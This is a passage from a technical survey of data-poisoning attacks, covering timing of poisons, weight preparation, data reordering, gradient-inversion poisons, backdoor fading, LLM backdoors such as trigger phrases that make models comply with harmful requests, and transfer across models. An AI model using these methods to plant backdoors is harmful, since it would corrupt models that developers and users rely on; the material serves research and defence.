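These two attacks did best overall against the final classifier, and teach-and-reinforce did best when the attacks were judged on every classifier produced during training. On each task, the best of the three beat both simple label flipping and an attack that ignored the order of the stream. The attacks did more damage when the learning rate fell as $1/t$. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that a classifier trained this way depends too heavily on its first few examples.

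### Preparing the weights for a later batch

A victim who monitors the model's accuracy can stop training when accuracy begins to fall. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack designed to evade this check. For many steps, the attacker feeds the model altered batches that barely affect its accuracy but leave it vulnerable to one particular later batch, the *trigger batch*. A single training step on that batch then sharply lowers the model's accuracy.

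By the same approximation as in gradient matching, a small step on the trigger batch lowers the loss on ordinary validation data in proportion to the dot product of the batch's gradient and the validation gradient. The dot product is normally positive, so training on the batch helps. During the preparation, the attacker moves the weights to a point where the dot product is strongly negative, whereas gradient matching changes a batch to suit the weights. To move the weights this way, each poisoned batch has to produce a gradient that lines up with the sum of the ordinary training gradient, which keeps accuracy up, and the gradient of the dot product, which drives the dot product down.

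Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs and then spent 1,000 steps preparing it, which left its accuracy at 82.09%. One step on an unaltered trigger batch cut its accuracy to 27.66%. However, the attacker in this experiment altered the gradients sent to the victim rather than the images.

The attack was much weaker when the attacker could change only images. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, a poisoned trigger batch on its own lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. With preparation, and with the trigger batch updated along the way, the final step lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, from 80.0% to 71.1%. Pang and colleagues also report an 11.1-point drop, but they got it by raising the victim's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1, which a data poisoner can't do.

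Even the 8.9-point drop required a powerful attacker, who altered every image in each batch during the preparation. The attacker must also supply the trigger batch or know in advance what it will contain.

Preparation was most useful against victims who clip gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a set length. Without clipping, one poisoned gradient, if made large enough, cut accuracy to 10% with no preparation. When the victim clipped gradients to a length of 10, single poisoned steps left accuracy at 70% or higher, while prepared attacks cut it to 21–34%. Clipping to 0.1 kept accuracy above 76% even after preparation, but clipping also slows ordinary training.

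### Reordering clean data

An attacker who controls the order of the training data may not need any poisons. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) changed only the order in which the victim trained on the data, without altering any images or labels.

Suppose a one-weight model starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards each training example. Its data are ten 0s and ten 2s. If the 0s come first, it finishes at 1.42, and if the 2s come first, it finishes at 0.58, because the later examples undo part of the earlier updates. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the results would be 1.01 and 0.99. Order therefore matters only if each update moves the weights far enough to change the later gradients.

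In an attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker trains a surrogate model alongside the victim and uses it to rank the training examples by loss. The attacker can then slow the victim's learning by feeding it the examples in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest. The researchers reported that a single epoch in a bad order could even undo the victim's earlier progress.

Choosing which clean examples go into a batch can also plant a backdoor. The attacker computes the gradient that backdoored examples would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient. This is gradient matching by selection, and it changes no pixels. Someone who only contributes examples can't do this, because it requires control over the software that shuffles and delivers the data.

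### Turning harmful gradients into images

In some forms of distributed training, participants send gradients instead of data. A malicious participant can send any list of numbers as its gradient. Researchers had shown that such *gradient attacks* can lower a deep network's accuracy to the level of random guessing. One-off data poisons that made up a small share of the training set had never done so much damage.

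Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, pointed out that the comparison was unfair, because gradient attackers could act at every training step while data poisoners acted only once. They gave the data poisoner the same opportunity. Their attacker sees the current weights and knows the victim's update rule but can't see the clean examples in the batch. The attacker does have a separate sample of similar data, and at each step does the following:

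1. Estimate the clean gradient from the separate sample.
2. Work out the gradient that a gradient attacker would send.
3. Adjust the pixels of the poisons until their training gradient resembles it.
4. Add the poisons to the batch.

The third step uses gradient inversion, which researchers developed to reconstruct people's private images from the gradients they had shared. An attacker reconstructing a private image knows that some image produced the gradient. But a malicious gradient is an invented list of numbers, and there may be no image that produces it, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has weights.

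These figures come from the 2024 preprint of the same paper. The victim was a small convolutional network that reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. Sending malicious gradients directly, as 1% of each batch, reduced its accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing. Using poisoned images instead, also at 1%, made training diverge in three of four runs.

Only one type of malicious gradient, Little is Enough, worked this well. It shifts each entry of the average clean gradient by a multiple of that entry's usual spread. Another type, gradient ascent, tries to reverse the batch's average gradient, but images made to produce it barely slowed training at 1% poison. To reverse the average, a poison making up 1% of the batch needs a gradient more than 99 times as long as the average clean one. A participant can send a gradient that long directly, but a valid image may not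 be able to produce one.

Little is Enough also got past MultiKrum, a defence that discards gradients far from the others. Bouaziz and colleagues set MultiKrum to tolerate 10% malicious gradients. When 5% of the batch was poisoned, it accepted about 91% of the Little is Enough poisons, and the victim's accuracy fell sharply. It accepted almost none of the poisons made by gradient ascent.

The image attack failed to destroy networks trained with Adam, which rescales each step, but it slowed their training. With 20% of each batch poisoned, the network took 22 epochs instead of 4 to reach its best accuracy, which fell from 67% to 62%. A small vision transformer trained with Adam was also harder to damage. The main experiments allowed any valid image with any label as a poison, and the attack was weaker when poisons had to stay close to real images.

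Engstrom and colleagues' one-off poisons, at 2.5% of the training set, left a network with 78% accuracy. Live access therefore seems to make a large difference, though the two experiments used different networks and training routines. The published paper describes its setting as a worst case.

### Who can see the current weights

Live access to the model is most plausible in *federated learning*, where a central server sends the current model to many users' devices. Each device trains the model on local data and returns an updated copy, and the server averages the copies. Anyone who joins therefore receives a new checkpoint whenever the server selects their device.

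That may not happen often, so a participant still has to forecast what other users will do in between. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker that simulates several future rounds and differentiates through them. The attacker uses its own data to imitate the other users. In one test, it made 100 of 20,000 contributions, all in the first 500 rounds. By the end of training, the backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attack that planned only for the current round. This attacker returned altered weights. A participant who could change only their own training data would face the same limits as Bouaziz and colleagues' attacker.

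Services that learn continuously from their users, such as recommendation systems, are natural targets for streaming attacks. Outsiders can easily feed them data but usually can't see their weights. Zhang and colleagues' attacker doesn't need to see the weights, because they can calculate each new set from the initial model, the training step and every example so far. Few outsiders would know all of that, and any example they missed would make their copy of the weights slightly wrong. An employee with access to the servers could read the weights directly.

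A developer who retrains a model periodically might release its weights, collect new data for a few months, train the model further and release it again. Each release gives the attacker the exact checkpoint from which the next round will start, so the attacker can revise the poisons between rounds but not during one. In the one-weight model, the attacker knows that $\theta$ is 1 but must pick a single $p$ for the whole round. The right choice is 11 if the round lasts one step, about 4 if it lasts five, and 3 if it lasts very long.

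If the victim fixes the dataset before training starts, the attacker can't use live weights. The victim shuffles the poisons into a random order and reuses the same ones in every epoch. Even an attacker who stole each new checkpoint could not supply 11 at one step and 3 at the next. Souri and colleagues' attacker retrains a surrogate during crafting and responds to its updated weights, but still has to hand over one final set of poisons before the victim's first step.

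## How poisons lose their effect as training moves on

If an attacker can't revise the poisons during training, the victim may train on them thousands of steps away from the checkpoint the attacker used to choose them. The attacker's prediction can then become less accurate, because the victim's weights have changed by the time it trains on the poison. Using more recent checkpoints reduces this problem. Even when the poison works as predicted, later training on clean data can undo its effect, and more recent checkpoints don't prevent that.

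### Stale predictions

Gradient matching offers the simplest case. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the adversarial gradient at the attacker's checkpoint and $g_{\text{now}}$ the adversarial gradient at the weights where the victim trains on the poison. Suppose the poison's gradient $g_P$ points exactly along $g_{\text{old}}$, and still does at the new weights. One small step on the poison then lowers the adversarial loss by about

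$$\eta \, \|g_P\| \, \|g_{\text{now}}\| \, \cos(g_{\text{old}}, g_{\text{now}})$$

A poison matched at the current weights, with a gradient of the same length, would lower the attacker's loss by $\eta \, \|g_P\| \, \|g_{\text{now}}\|$. The cosine between $g_P$ and $g_{\text{now}}$ is the fraction of that reduction the old poison still achieves. At a cosine of 0 the poison has no effect, and at a negative cosine it raises the attacker's loss.

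Suppose $g_{\text{old}}$ was $(3, 4)$ and the poison has the same gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the attacker predicts that one step will lower the adversarial loss by 2.5. If $g_{\text{now}}$ is $(5, 0)$, the cosine is 0.6 and the loss falls by only 1.5.

In a real network, the poison's own gradient also changes with the weights, which can make the error larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues found that gradients at different checkpoints were nearly orthogonal, but they measured gradients with respect to pixels, so this cosine can't be read from their results.

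Staleness is much less of a problem for poisons that openly show the behaviour the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues wrote poisons in which English text switches to German after a trigger. The adversarial loss for that backdoor is the model's loss on German text after the trigger, so the gradients of the poison and the adversarial loss come from the same kind of example and should roughly agree at any checkpoint. Because these poisons were fixed text that wasn't optimized on a checkpoint, experiments with them can show how readily a model learns a poison at different times and how long the effect lasts, but not how quickly an optimized poison goes stale.

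### Fading under clean training

If each clean training step removed a tenth of the remaining shift that a poison had caused in the weights, $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the shift would be left after 20 steps and almost none after 100. Only poisons from the last few dozen steps of training would then matter.

In real networks, the shift a poison causes fades at different rates in different directions. Near a minimum of the loss, each step of gradient descent removes a fraction of the shift equal to the learning rate times the curvature in that direction, so the shift disappears quickly where the loss curves sharply and slowly where it is nearly flat. The table shows how much of the shift remains for three hypothetical poisons. The third has half its shift in a direction that loses a tenth per step and half in one that loses a thousandth.

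| Clean steps | A tenth lost per step | A hundredth lost per step | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 18% |

The third poison fades faster than the second at first but lasts longer. An attacker or defender who measures a poison's effect only once, soon after the model trains on it, can't tell how long the effect will last.

### The same poison at three checkpoints

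Souly and colleagues tested the timing of poisons on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose original run lasted 143,000 batches. They took its checkpoints from batches 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 and trained each one on ten batches containing only poisons. Each poison was ordinary text with a trigger of three Latin-sounding words at a random place, followed by 300 tokens of German translation. All three models trained at the low learning rate the original run had reached by batch 142,000, so any difference between them would come from their weights and not from the size of the training steps.

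They found no such difference. All three models had a strong backdoor after four poisoned batches, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. At each checkpoint's original learning rate, about the same number of batches was enough, but the results at batch 35,000 were noisier.

However, the dose was very large. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so the four batches contained about 4,100 poisons in a row. A dose that overwhelms the model at every checkpoint could hide differences between checkpoints that would appear with a smaller dose.

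To measure how quickly the poison's effect fades, they trained the last checkpoint on five poisoned batches, then on clean text for the roughly 1,000 steps left in the original schedule. The backdoor's success rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. This decline is much slower than losing a fixed share at each step, and a mixture of directions that fade quickly and slowly could produce it.

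The learning rate was at its lowest point of the run, though, and backdoors fade more slowly at low learning rates. Souly and colleagues also didn't continue the run from the earliest checkpoint, which had 108,000 batches left. The experiment therefore can't show whether a backdoor planted a quarter of the way through pretraining would still work at the end.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon removed this mistake, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. An early poison may be harder for a defender to notice because the model has time to stop reacting to similar phrases.

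### How many poisons, and how close together

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. Their main finding, which is also relevant to fading, was that about 250 documents were enough to create the gibberish backdoor at every model size. The attack failed with only 100. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

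The largest models didn't need many more poisons than the smaller ones, even though they trained on much more clean text between poisons. They should have needed many more if clean text erased a fixed share of the backdoor per token. The backdoor may fade slowly, or, as Souly and colleagues suggest, larger models may learn more from each example, which could make up for the extra clean text. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. The number of poisons still mattered far more than the amount of clean text, and model size can't explain this because the models compared were the same size.

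A separate experiment resumed training from Pythia's halfway checkpoint and varied both the share of poisons in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often the model trained on one (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The spacing between poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisons needed. With more poisons in each poisoned batch, the model needed more poisons in total and only slightly fewer steps.

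Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. In the models trained from scratch, most of the 250 poisoned documents probably landed in different batches, so roughly 250 steps included one. Those runs therefore can't show whether the number of documents or the number of steps mattered more.

The packing also affected how long the backdoor lasted. Three different mixtures each brought its success rate to about 100%, but clean training then weakened it at different speeds. In one model, the success rate fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps, like the third poison in the table. The researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture lasts longest because they had only three to compare.

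### Poisoning at the start or end of fine-tuning

The position of the poisons in the training data mattered more when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. The poisons trained the model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. The researchers spread the poisons evenly through the data, put them all at the start, or put them all at the end.

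Spreading the poisoned examples throughout training worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100. Putting them at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 clean examples reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

With only 20 poisons, the order had the opposite effect, and they could create a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. Fading can't explain this, since poisons at the end have no clean training after them. Outdated gradients can't easily explain it either, because the poisons were fixed examples of the behaviour. The clean fine-tuning seems to have made the model harder to poison, since fewer poisons were enough at the end when less clean fine-tuning came before them. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation.

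This differs from the Pythia result, where earlier clean training had no visible effect. The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used very different numbers of poisons (20 in one, thousands in the other) and different models, behaviours and kinds of training.

The learning rate also affects how well poisons work. The experiments on order kept it constant. When it fell steadily during fine-tuning, poisons at the end became much less effective. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting a learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisons needed for an 80% success rate from 20 to 90. Wang and Chaudhuri had likewise found that the best time to poison a linear classifier depends on the learning rate schedule.

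### What models forget when nobody attacks them

*Train Once, Answer All* ran ten experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 100,000 steps. It spread its backdoor poisons evenly through the data, so they can't show the effect of timing, but it also inserted ordinary text and watermarks at known steps.

In one experiment, researchers replaced a whole batch of training text every 10,000 steps and tracked the model's loss on the replacement batch. The loss was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on that batch, then rose back towards the loss of a model that had never trained on it.

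The delay probably comes from momentum, which makes the optimizer step along a running average of recent gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, a batch's gradient contributes only 10% of its total update immediately and 93% within 25 steps. An attacker who simulates one or two steps of plain gradient descent would miss this delay.

Another experiment added random noise to the embeddings of some training examples every 1,000 steps. The noise served as a watermark, because a model that has learned it responds to that particular noise more than expected by chance. Later watermarks were easier to detect in the finished model, which is further evidence that recent data have the most influence.

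The effect of repeated text may last longer. In *Train Once, Answer All*, researchers inserted benchmark questions and their answers early in training, and the model had lost most of the resulting advantage by the end. Questions repeated 144 times still had a statistically significant effect after roughly 150 billion more tokens. The role of repetition is uncertain, though, because questions repeated 4 times also had a significant effect, while those repeated 12 or 36 times did not. The paper attributes this pattern to differences between the groups of questions.

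In these results, as in the Pythia experiments, the effect of data is usually strongest soon after the model trains on it and then declines. However, how quickly a model forgets ordinary text is a poor guide to how quickly a backdoor fades. Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to directly weaken the model's response to it. For example, Bouaziz and colleagues' crafted secrets were just as detectable after training on another billion tokens of clean text.

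Someone who controls the data during training can also make up for forgetting. In another experiment, an algorithm tested the model's recall of some invented facts every 1,000 steps. It inserted more texts about them if recall was behind schedule and fewer if it was ahead. The model finished with 25% accuracy on questions about these facts, although the texts made up only 0.012% of the training data. The facts were harmless, but an attacker with live access to the data could use the same kind of feedback to keep a poison's effect from fading.

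### A theory of changing sensitivity

If poisons keep arriving throughout training, old effects fade while new ones build up. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* studies the balance between them. Its experiments compare poisoned models with clean ones at the same stage of training and measure $\Delta$, the relative increase in *perplexity* on clean text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If $\epsilon$ is the share of the training data that is poisoned, the results approximately fit

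$$\Delta \approx C\, \epsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ describes how quickly the damage grows with the amount of poison. Doubling the poison doubles the damage if $a$ is 1, and multiplies it by about 2.8 if $a$ is 1.5. In a 774-million-parameter model, $C$ and $a$ changed steadily from one checkpoint to the next. Both were higher in larger models at a comparable point in training.

A simple argument would give an exponent of 2. A small share of poison moves the trained weights by a distance proportional to $\epsilon$, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so this argument isn't enough to explain them.

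Its explanation starts from a late checkpoint of a poisoned run. After a further training time $T$, the poison's effect on the weights, for each unit of $\epsilon$, is

$$\psi(T) = e^{-H_0 T}\, \psi^{\text{in}} + \psi_f(T)$$

$\psi^{\text{in}}$ is the shift already present at the checkpoint, and the factor in front of it describes how that shift fades. The matrix $H_0$ contains the fading rate for each direction. The second term, $\psi_f(T)$, is the growing shift caused by poisons that arrive after the checkpoint.

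In any one direction the old shift fades exponentially, as in the example where each step removes a tenth. But the theory assumes a great many nearly flat directions, so the total across all directions shrinks only as a power of $T$, which is much slower. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters supported that assumption. New poison also builds up most in flat directions. If poisons add one unit of shift at every step, the total levels off at 10 units in a direction that loses a tenth per step, and at 1,000 in one that loses a thousandth.

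The theory predicts that $a$ starts near 1. It should then rise towards a value between 1 and 2 in larger models and fall towards 0 in smaller ones. At $a = 0$, the damage no longer depends on the share of poison.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* acknowledges that these predictions rest on several assumptions about language models, including that training lasts about as long as it takes the old and new effects to balance. The experiments used more poison than most backdoor attacks and measured general damage, which a backdoor attacker tries to avoid. A model's general sensitivity to poison can therefore change during training even if it learns a backdoor equally fast at every checkpoint, as in the Pythia experiment.

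The theory and the Pythia measurements broadly agree on how a poison's effect fades. Both suggest a long, slow decline rather than the loss of a fixed share at each step.

### Backdoors that later training hides

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model in several further stages, often with data from different sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a backdoor as a model goes through these stages. In the first stage, they fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of good answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusal examples by adding the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

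Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or about 90 examples, was enough for the backdoor to work over 90% of the time. But a clean second stage reduced its success rate to almost zero. This happened with both direct preference optimization (DPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a model to score well with a reward model.

Souly and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning could nearly eliminate their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions answered in English, which directly opposes what the backdoor taught. This counters the backdoor more strongly than training on unrelated clean text, so the result doesn't conflict with the slow fading they saw in pretraining.

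A success rate near zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the second stage using the same phrase, the earlier poisons made the attack stronger. The table gives results for the smallest model after DPO.

| Refusals poisoned in the first stage | Answer pairs poisoned in DPO | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
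| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets split in different ways. However, the percentages are of two different datasets, so adding them doesn't give a number of examples.

The evidence from PPO is more convincing. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data and poisoning the first stage each had almost no effect alone. Together they created a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Some trace of the first backdoor must therefore have survived the training that appeared to remove it.

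In a three-stage experiment on Llama-3 8B, however, a clean DPO stage between two poisoned stages suppressed the first backdoor so well that the later poisoning couldn't revive it. A backdoor planted during DPO lasted better into the poisoned PPO stage. When two attackers used different trigger phrases and a prompt contained both, the phrase from the later stage largely determined the response.

### Examples that act early or late

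The effect of a changed example can also grow during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used influence functions to choose which training answers to rewrite, and tracked the effects throughout whole fine-tuning runs. In one test, the researchers replaced the chosen answers with ones that declined to answer. Throughout training, they compared how often the resulting model declined unanswerable questions with how often a model from an unaltered run did so at the same step.

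Rewriting the examples ranked as most helpful often caused a large early increase that gradually shrank. Rewriting those ranked as most harmful often had an effect that started smaller but kept growing. But in Gemma3-4B, one of the four models, rewriting the examples ranked as most harmful didn't produce the largest final effect.

The early effect may shrink because the altered model forgets what it learned from the poison, but the comparison subtracts the unaltered model's results. If that model also learns to decline more questions during fine-tuning, the gap narrows even if the altered model has forgotten nothing. The edits in Infusion also had less effect when the victim model trained for longer, but they were small changes to images or text, while these rewrites replaced whole answers.

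An influence score is a single number calculated at one set of weights, so it can't show whether an example affects the model early or late in training. An attacker who relies on it could pick examples whose effect peaks long before training ends.

Researchers could separate fading from staleness by crafting poisons on one checkpoint and inserting them at that checkpoint and at several later ones. The change in adversarial loss immediately after each insertion would measure staleness, and any further change after some clean training would measure fading. Researchers could run this experiment on Pythia's public checkpoints.

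## Whether poisons carry over to other models and training runs

Fading and staleness would weaken poisons even if the attacker could copy the victim's training exactly. Usually the attacker can't, and crafts the poisons on surrogates that may differ from the victim in several ways:

- The random seed sets the victim's starting weights, so the victim may lack the quirks that the poisons exploit in the surrogate.
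- The order of the data determines which clean examples share a batch with a poison and which come later and may undo its effect.
- The learning rate, batch size and optimizer determine how far each poison moves the weights.
- *Augmentation*, the random cropping and flipping that many victims apply to their training images, alters the poisons too, and with them their gradients.
- A network with a different architecture may learn different features from the same images, so a faint pattern that changes one network may have no effect on another.
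- A larger or smaller model may need a different number of poisons to learn the same behaviour.

The earlier model trains on one clean point and one poison $p$, starting from a weight of 0. An attacker who wants the weight to reach 2 in five steps, and expects a learning rate of 0.1, needs a $p$ of about 4.95. If the victim halves the learning rate, that poison moves the weight only to 1.22 in five steps. With enough steps, both learning rates would lead to the same weight, 2.97, because this model's loss has only one minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, so a different learning rate can also change where training ends.

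### Changed settings and architectures

In 2020, Huang and colleagues tested how well their poisons worked when the victim's training settings differed from the attacker's. They altered photos of dogs to make a network classify ten particular birds as dogs, crafting the poisons on a small convolutional network, ConvNetBN, with fixed training settings. They then poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 30 victim models per bird, varying the learning rate, the batch size and the methods used to limit overfitting. Augmentation and large changes in learning rate or batch size made the attack only slightly less successful.

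Geiping and colleagues found augmentation much more damaging to gradient matching, unless the attacker also used it during crafting. Huang and colleagues' poisons may be less affected because they also shift an image's colours, and cropping or flipping leaves those shifts in place.

Huang and colleagues also crafted poisons on three architectures, ConvNetBN, VGG13 and ResNet20, and tested them on one another. Poisons made on ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on the other two. Transfer from VGG13 to ResNet20 was much weaker than the reverse. ResNet20's own poisons worked on it 72% of the time, so the weak transfer seems to come from crafting on VGG13 rather than from ResNet20 being especially hard to poison. Unlike the other two, VGG13 has no batch normalization, a step that standardizes a layer's outputs across each batch. Huang and colleagues suggest that this step may keep poisons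 from overfitting to the model used to craft them.

Earlier work recommends that attackers craft poisons on whichever architecture produces the strongest ones. Results from later attacks don't support a simple rule either. In FLIP, the victim model's architecture mattered more than whether the surrogate model had the same one, and Infusion's edits transferred weakly and unevenly.

Google's Cloud AutoML was a harder test because the attacker could not see the architecture or training settings. Huang and colleagues uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons crafted on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each target bird. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 15% of the time and barely affected ordinary accuracy. The attack can therefore work on a system the attacker knows almost nothing about, but its success rate is very uncertain with only 20 models. Four successes, for example,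 would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%.

### Why one success proves little

The same poisons can succeed on one victim and fail on another that differs only in its random seed. Huang and colleagues trained 72 ResNet20 victims at each of three poison levels and tracked the adversarial loss for one bird image. Without poison, every victim classified the bird correctly, and with 5% poison, nearly all misclassified it as a dog. With 0.5%, the loss stayed near the boundary between success and failure. It also fluctuated from one training step to the next, so the result could depend on when training stopped.

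Success rates also varied widely across 20 target photos of aeroplanes, and the choice of photo mattered more than the choice of classes. Huang and colleagues therefore based their main results on ten targets, with six victim models each.

These 60 results may contain less information than they appear to. With $m$ targets and $n$ victims per target, the standard error of the average success rate is

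$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{target}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{m\,n}}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{target}}$ measures how much the success rate varies between targets, and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the outcome varies between victims attacked on the same target. If every target has a 50% success rate, the standard error for ten targets and six victims per target is about 6 percentage points. If the attack always works on half of the targets and never on the rest, the standard error is about 16 points, and training more victims per target doesn't reduce it. For a fixed number of training runs, using a new target for each run gives the most precise estimate.

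### Older attacks under equal conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested several published attacks with 100 trials per experiment. They picked the target, the class to poison and the images to alter at random for each trial. Earlier papers had often tested only one or two pairs of classes, with as few as ten trials.

They first recreated four attacks under roughly the original conditions, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Two of the attacks, Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, target a single image by manipulating how a pretrained network represents the poisons. The other two create backdoors triggered by a small patch.

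| Conditions | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimizer and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim with a different architecture | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

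On a different architecture, three of the attacks became almost useless. The Clean-Label Backdoor lost no strength, because its original test had already used a different architecture. When Schwarzschild and colleagues merely replaced the target image with its mirror image, Feature Collision's success rate fell to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%. This sensitivity is a problem for an attacker who wants a model to misclassify a physical object, such as a car, because the attacker can't know exactly which photo the model will see.

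In the second row, they trained with gradient descent with momentum and standardized the pixel values. They concluded that networks trained this way are harder to poison than those trained with Adam. That was true for Convex Polytope, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam under otherwise similar conditions. But Feature Collision did slightly better without Adam, so augmentation and standardized pixels probably explain most of its decline.

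The amount of training data also mattered, even with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. Convex Polytope always succeeded with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Over the same increase, the Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%. The share of poisoned data is therefore not enough to compare two attacks or to predict how well either will work on a larger dataset.

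Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks under the same rules, with pixel changes of at most 8/255. Gradient matching was by far the strongest against CIFAR-10 victim models trained from scratch, and Geiping and colleagues found the same in this benchmark. The two groups measured the same success rates on ResNet-18 and VGG11, but 25% and 36% on MobileNetV2, so results from 100 trials can still differ because of chance or small differences in set-up.

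The ranking changed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with more classes. Bullseye Polytope, which had averaged 2.3% on CIFAR-10, reached 44%, compared with 32% for gradient matching. Each attack had only 25 trials, so it isn't clear which is better. Bullseye Polytope was also the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 victims that kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new last layer. It succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had that network and 8.5% when the victim used a different architecture. The benchmark did not include Huang and colleagues' attack.

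### Crafting for an unfavourable victim

Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning, the method by He and colleagues that shifts a surrogate's weights before crafting, is a shortcut to a broader goal. Ideally, the attacker would consider every model that fits the poisoned data well and craft poisons for the one on which the attack works worst:

$$\min_{P} \; \max_{\theta} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, \theta) \le \tau$$

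The limit $\tau$ is the highest training loss that still counts as a good fit. Models from any seed, optimizer or architecture could meet this limit, so searching all of them is impossible. The practical version therefore considers only weights close to those of one surrogate model.

If $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial gradient at the surrogate's weights $\theta^*$, a shift $v$ of length $\rho$ along it changes the adversarial loss to roughly

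$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^* + v) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) + \rho\, \|g_{\text{adv}}\| \quad \text{with} \quad v = \rho\, \frac{g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

The second term penalizes poisons that leave the adversarial loss steep, because a small change in the weights could then undo the attack. Suppose one set of poisons gives an adversarial loss of 0.2 with a gradient of length 20, and another gives 0.5 with a gradient of length 4. With $\rho = 0.05$, their estimated worst losses are 1.2 and 0.7. This attacker would therefore choose the second set, even though an ordinary attacker would choose the first for its lower adversarial loss.

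The version for gradient matching departs from this goal. Its surrogate is already trained and its weights stay fixed, so changing the poisons doesn't change the surrogate's loss or its steepness. The attacker computes the adversarial gradient once, at the shifted weights, and alters the poisons to match it. The shift therefore changes the gradient that the attacker matches, but the attacker never checks whether a model trained on the poisons ends up in a flatter region of the loss.

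The method still made gradient matching more successful in the test described earlier. He et al. also report that it strengthened attacks when victims used other training algorithms, including some defences, or other architectures. The method doesn't directly account for new architectures, because shifting a ResNet-18's weights only gives another ResNet-18. But poisons that rely less on one exact set of weights may rely more on features that many networks learn.

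### Learning which sets of poisons work

Muhamed and colleagues trained a small text model to predict which sets of poisons would work best on LLaMA-3-8B. They tested this method, SAILS, on three backdoors. In "refusal", the poisoned model refuses harmless requests that contain a certain date. In "command", the same date makes it output a command that deletes files. In "compliance", a passphrase makes it agree to harmful requests.

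Every poison contains the trigger and the unwanted response, so the attacker only has to decide which requests to attach them to. With 900 candidate requests, there are about 27 billion possible sets of four. The attacker first trains the text model on the results of 500 random sets, then repeats three steps:

1. Score 500,000 new sets with the text model and pick ten, mostly those with the best predictions but with a few at random.
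2. Fine-tune LLaMA-3-8B on each of those ten and measure the results.
3. Add the results to the text model's training data and retrain it.

The attacker uses the set with the best measured result, regardless of the text model's prediction. The text model learns to predict the loss on the unwanted response rather than the success rate, because 82% of random sets in the refusal task never worked. The loss still distinguishes sets that almost worked from sets that came nowhere close.

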